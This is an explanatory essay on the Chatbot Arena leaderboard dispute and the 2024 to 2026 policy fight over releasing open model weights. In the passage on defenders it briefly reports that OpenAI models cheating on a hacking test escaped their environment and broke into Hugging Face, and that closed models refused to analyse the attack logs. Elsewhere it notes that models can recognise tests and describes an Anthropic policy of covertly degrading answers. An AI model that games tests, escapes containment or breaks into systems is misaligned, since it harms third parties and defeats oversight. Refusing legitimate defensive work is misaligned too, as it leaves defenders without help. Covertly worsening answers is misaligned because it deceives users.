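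Zheng and colleagues had also introduced Chatbot Arena, the website that became the company Arena. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, using a formula in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores $R$:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

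A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time. A high rank is valuable publicity, especially for a small developer of open models, so an accusation of bias in April 2025 was serious.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests from the site to identify models that companies were testing under code names. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open-weight models appeared less often than closed ones.

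They estimated that closed models received 61.4% of the data from these contests, with Google and OpenAI getting about a fifth each. The 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. The data is useful for training. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also counted 205 models that Arena had more or less stopped showing to visitors, though it listed only 47 as retired. Of the models it had dropped without notice, 64% were open.

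Their other main complaint was about private testing. In early 2025 they found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site and 10 from Google. Arena published a score only for the model a company went on to release, so a company could test many versions and release the winner. If each of $N$ versions gets a measured score $\hat\beta_k$, part skill and part luck, then

$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)] > E[\hat\beta_k]$$

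To see how much this mattered, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also simulated the effect of testing many versions, but the paper reports inconsistent results: a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which it published under its own name rather than Stoica's. It said that any developer could test as many models as Arena had room for, under a policy published in March 2024, and that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It noted that the two scores for the identical model were within the normal margin of error. By its calculation, testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000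 votes, and the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so a gain there would not necessarily carry over to Arena.

The figures from LMArena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* for open models' share of the data are closer than the dispute suggests. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and criticized a figure of 8.8%, which excluded models with open weights only. Including those models brings the total in *The Leaderboard Illusion* to 38.6%.

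LMArena is right that new votes remove the luck from a winning score, but they don't remove the advantage of having picked the version, out of many, that its visitors like best. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, while Singh and colleagues see it as tuning a model to one website's audience. Their concern is reasonable, given how much raters liked a confident style in 2023. Willison complained that LMArena's first public replies had ignored the problem of companies choosing which results to reveal.

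The charge of bias against open models is weaker for private testing than for the share of data. Meta did the most private testing while preparing Llama 4, which has open weights. Private testing favored developers large enough to produce dozens of versions.

Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had demanded that Arena publish the scores of versions that companies chose not to release, but Arena did not agree to do so. They had found no university laboratory testing models privately, and a laboratory that can afford to train only one model gains little from being allowed to enter twenty.

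## The policy dispute over releasing weights

Stoica gave his views on AI regulation mostly in 2024 and 2025, before open-weight models had many of the abilities that now worry governments. Nishihara has said almost nothing publicly on the subject. When the dispute intensified in July 2026, most statements came from companies, including several with ties to Stoica.

### What the founders have signed

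In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state, hire an outside auditor and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths. These duties would also have covered copies that other people had modified for less than $10 million, so a company that released its weights would have been partly responsible for changes it could not see or stop.

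Stoica, signing as a Berkeley professor, is the first of 228 signatories on an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. The signatories wrote that the bill "would stifle open-source AI development", and that they would support evidence-based regulation that made AI safer in concrete ways. Joseph Gonzalez, the Berkeley colleague who signed second, added his own, stronger claim that the bill would "kill open-source development of models". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

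Stoica and 16 other researchers also published a fuller statement five days before the veto, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy". They wanted studies of marginal risk that compared AI with existing technologies such as search engines. They also wanted developers to disclose more about their models, including test results and any theft of weights, and thought a registry of capable models might help.

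None of this is an argument for releasing every model. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that studies of risk should inform decisions on "whether to release a model" and how to release it, which allows for withholding some models. They also proposed that researchers and officials agree in advance on how to respond if models reached certain abilities or caused certain harms. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is could still agree on what to do if a test showed that a model could help cause one.

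Stoica's two positions from that September are mostly compatible. SB 1047 would have produced some of the information that he and his co-authors wanted, such as incident reports. He may have objected to making developers responsible for modified copies rather than to disclosure, but the veto letter does not single out any provision. In July 2025 he and most of the same colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, went further on testing. They recommended that governments encourage developers to test models before release and to let trusted outsiders test them too, and that the law protect researchers who probe models in good faith.

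A demand for evidence can become a reason to do nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the 2024 proposal alongside Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new kind of regulation until "we understand the marginal risks of AI". This is a little unfair to Stoica and his co-authors, because they asked governments to gather the evidence. But they did not say how much evidence would be enough, and they left their plan of agreed responses to future meetings.

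Stoica and Casado published an article in *The Economist* in 2024. In November 2023, Casado's firm had sent President Biden a letter objecting to an executive order on AI. Press Herald named the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify among its signatories, and McNamara (2023), who also signed it, described its arguments in *Open Source AI*. Neither account mentions Stoica or Nishihara, so the letter can't be used as evidence of their views. They are also not among the notable signatories of The ATOM Project, a 2025 campaign for American open models, although Percy Liang, who worked with Stoica on the 2024 proposal, is.

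Nishihara did not sign the SB 1047 letter or help write the 2024 proposal. His arguments for open models have been about cost, fine-tuning and convenience for developers. Someone could accept all of them and still want governments to test powerful models before release.

### The July 2026 letter

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused the company of copying an American model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Fortune (2026) reported that Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft had organised.

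The signatories argue that open weights increase competition beyond model makers, because when anyone can run a model, cloud companies have to compete to host it and chip makers have to compete to supply the hardware. They also argue that open weights give customers control, because customers can keep the models they have adapted and move them to another host. Both arguments resemble the case for Ray, and they are the least disputed parts of the letter.

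On safety, the signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that more people can find and fix the flaws in an open model. They also warn that relying on a few closed models means one failure could do great damage.

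The signatories want the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, and to base any protections on "real and demonstrated harms". This is a looser standard than the one in a 2024 proposal Stoica helped write, under which a dangerous ability discovered in a laboratory could be enough to trigger a response. If governments wait for demonstrated harm, the weights that caused it will already be on thousands of computers.

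More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by 3 August. They include Databricks and Arena, which Stoica co-founded, and LMSYS and SkyPilot, which grew out of Berkeley projects he was involved in. Stoica himself does not appear to have commented on the letter publicly.

Anyscale and Nscale are not on the published list of the letter's signatories, but that does not mean they disagree with it. Anyscale announced its sale six days after the letter came out and may have been busy with the sale. Nscale's largest customer, Anthropic, didn't sign either, but there is no evidence that this influenced Nscale.

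### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the most prominent company to stay off the list, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models from competition. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, calling open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and denying that the company had ever advocated banning open weights.

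Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. Such a government could train the model in secret, so banning published weights would not help. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, but says that banning American businesses from using them would do little to reduce it, because law-abiding companies are unlikely to be the attackers.

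He asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Models from startups and universities would mostly be exempt because they are less capable. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but disputed the claim that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

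Amodei's testing rule treats open and closed models alike, but would probably affect open ones more. If a closed model did badly, its owner could add filters and monitor customers, while the developer of an open model might have to withhold the weights. Mandatory testing could therefore block the release of some of the most capable open models, but that would depend on what regulators did with the results, and Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails.

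Making the weights themselves safer could help resolve the dispute. Amodei cited research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies", which generally aim to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model during training so that the developer can leave that part out of the public version. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing material, which should be harder than undoing its training to refuse. Amodei called such methods promising, which does not mean that developers can depend on them.

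Testing has weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warned, for example, that models can recognise a test. Amodei acknowledged that testing would also have to be global, because an American rule would not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing its weights. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Testing before release fits what Stoica and his colleagues recommended in 2025, except that they wanted governments to encourage it and Amodei wants to require it.

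### When nobody has to install the patch

The signatories' comparison with open-source software depends on people installing the fixes. Those at risk from a software flaw are usually the ones who install the fix. A bank that learns of a security flaw in its web server has a strong reason to patch it, though some banks are slow to do so.

The comparison works well for model flaws that hurt the user. If an open model writes insecure code or has a hidden backdoor, outside researchers can find the problem, the developer can publish corrected weights, and users will want to switch to them.

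Misuse is different because the person running the model is the attacker, who has no reason to install a safer version. If researchers announce that a model can help write malicious software, they may show attackers which version to download. Scrutiny therefore helps most against misuse when it happens before release.

David Siegel, a founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, defended the software comparison in Fortune (2026) three weeks before the letter. He accepted that a paper only describes an ability while a released model provides it. But he argued that published science can also help people do harm, and "we don't respond by classifying physics". The United States has, however, kept nuclear weapon designs secret since the 1940s while leaving most of physics open. That precedent suggests restricting a few dangerous abilities and leaving most models alone, which is close to what Amodei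 proposed.

The letter's claim about defenders has better support, at least for cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a hacking test escaped from their test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself.

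The break-in shows that closed models can be dangerous even while their owner controls them, and that a defender may need a model that no other company can switch off or restrict. OpenAI and its competitors could give trusted defenders versions that refuse less often, but a small company under attack may not have time to apply. But someone can be held responsible for a closed model. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, noted that Hugging Face had OpenAI to turn to after the attack. A company attacked with a downloaded model may never learn who ran it.

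The letter does not discuss biology, where the argument about defenders is weaker. A defender who finds a software flaw may be able to fix it within hours. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Giving both sides the same model would do little to close that gap.

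### Marginal risk after 2024

Arguments that releasing weights adds little marginal risk depend on the models available at the time. In a September 2024 statement that Stoica signed, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that current models might not pose devastating dangers, but that they expected "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" in the near future.

For cyberattacks, it has not lasted. No model available in 2024 could have broken into Hugging Face unaided, as OpenAI's models did. Those models were closed, but the leading open model for cyber tasks was only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in October 2026. If the gap stays that size, anyone may be able to download a model with similar skills in early 2027. It would not necessarily do as much damage, because an attacker would still need the computing power to run it and defenders would have better tools by then.

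Supporters of release can answer that attackers already have access to powerful closed models. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it objected to the export order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said the ability that prompted the order was widely available elsewhere and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web saw the same reasoning in the July letter.

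The resemblance is real, but OpenAI can still block people who abuse GPT-5.5, so the model's existence better supports allowing another closed model than releasing one with open weights. Artzi compared the choice to "leaving the pistol on the table and locking it in the cabinet", while accepting that the lock can fail.

The estimate of added risk also depends on the baseline. A leading open model of 2026 adds a great deal of cyberattack risk compared with search engines, the baseline in the 2024 proposal, but a model slightly better than Kimi K3 may add almost none beyond what Kimi K3 already does. Officials need the comparison with Kimi K3 to judge what blocking the next release would achieve, and the comparison with search engines to judge how much society has to defend against.

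Most open models are far from the frontier, and the old argument still holds for them. A small model that sorts customer complaints doesn't become dangerous because a much larger one can hack. But findings from 2023 or 2024 may no longer apply to the few open models near the frontier. Siegel asked whether open models "add meaningful risk beyond what is already available", and answering that for these few requires new tests.

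### Concentration and China

The case for open weights concerns control of AI as well as safety. In July 2026, Andy Konwinski, who co-founded Databricks with Stoica, published the essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepted that advanced models could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objected that a handful of companies were coming to decide who could do leading research and on what terms.

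Konwinski's main example was an Anthropic policy under which its product could give users worse answers, without telling them, when they appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thought the deeper problem was that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. This is a good argument against leaving such decisions to one company, though requiring companies to disclose these policies would also have dealt with this case.

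Konwinski wanted a research commons, a shared institution with public and private money where scientists could work with the most advanced models without joining a private laboratory. He did not call for "openness at all costs". Such an institution could give thousands of researchers access to a model without publishing its weights, so the danger of concentration is a stronger argument for wide access than for unrestricted release. However, researchers would depend on the commons to admit them, whereas they could use downloaded weights without anyone's permission. Konwinski and Stoica's shared company is not evidence that Stoica holds these views.

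Releasing a model's weights lets many companies run and adapt it, but control over the next model stays with whoever can pay to train it. Volunteers can write software in their spare time, as Artzi pointed out, but they cannot donate the processors and electricity needed to train a leading model. The ATOM Project recommended in 2025 that the United States support several laboratories devoted to open models, each with at least 10,000 leading processors.

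In practice this has often meant Chinese companies. By August 2025, according to the ATOM Project, more than 40% of new language models on Hugging Face each month were adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Meta's share had fallen from nearly 50% to 15%. An American ban on Chinese open models would therefore hurt many American researchers and startups and would not stop foreign attackers from using them. Amodei and the signatories of the July letter agree that such a ban would be a mistake.

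The signatories and Amodei differ more on how to stay ahead of China. The signatories want America to build more open models, while Amodei prioritizes denying China advanced chips. He also thinks distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. In their letter, the signatories defend distillation as a normal research technique and ask the government to pursue only unlawful copying. Stoica's students used a modest form of distillation when they trained Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distillation, Artzi argued, their open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", and the supply of good open models partly depends on closed laboratories continuing to spend.

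### Who stands to gain

Axios observed that a company's position on open weights often follows from how it makes money. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when more models are in use. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free competitors could force its prices down. It was also preparing to go public at the time of the letter. Databricks gains when customers adapt models to their own data. Stoica has an academic interest as well, because research like his laboratory's is much easier when students can examine the weights. Artzi, who works for Google DeepMind as well as Cornell, admitted that open models were a lifeline for his own research.

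This explanation has limits. OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they mostly sell closed models. They may have wanted to avoid a precedent for regulating models, or to avoid looking hostile to a popular cause. Amodei opposed a ban that he acknowledged would protect American AI companies from competition, though action against distillation would also protect Anthropic's business. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found it hard to understand why an industry that had itself been sued over training on allegedly pirated books would complain about distillation.

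Commercial interest is a good reason to check a claim. Customers can find out whether an open model saves them money by trying it, but they can't find out by themselves whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Most of the companies best placed to investigate that have something to sell. In 2025, Stoica and his colleagues sensibly proposed bringing in outside testers and having them disclose who paid them and how much access they had.
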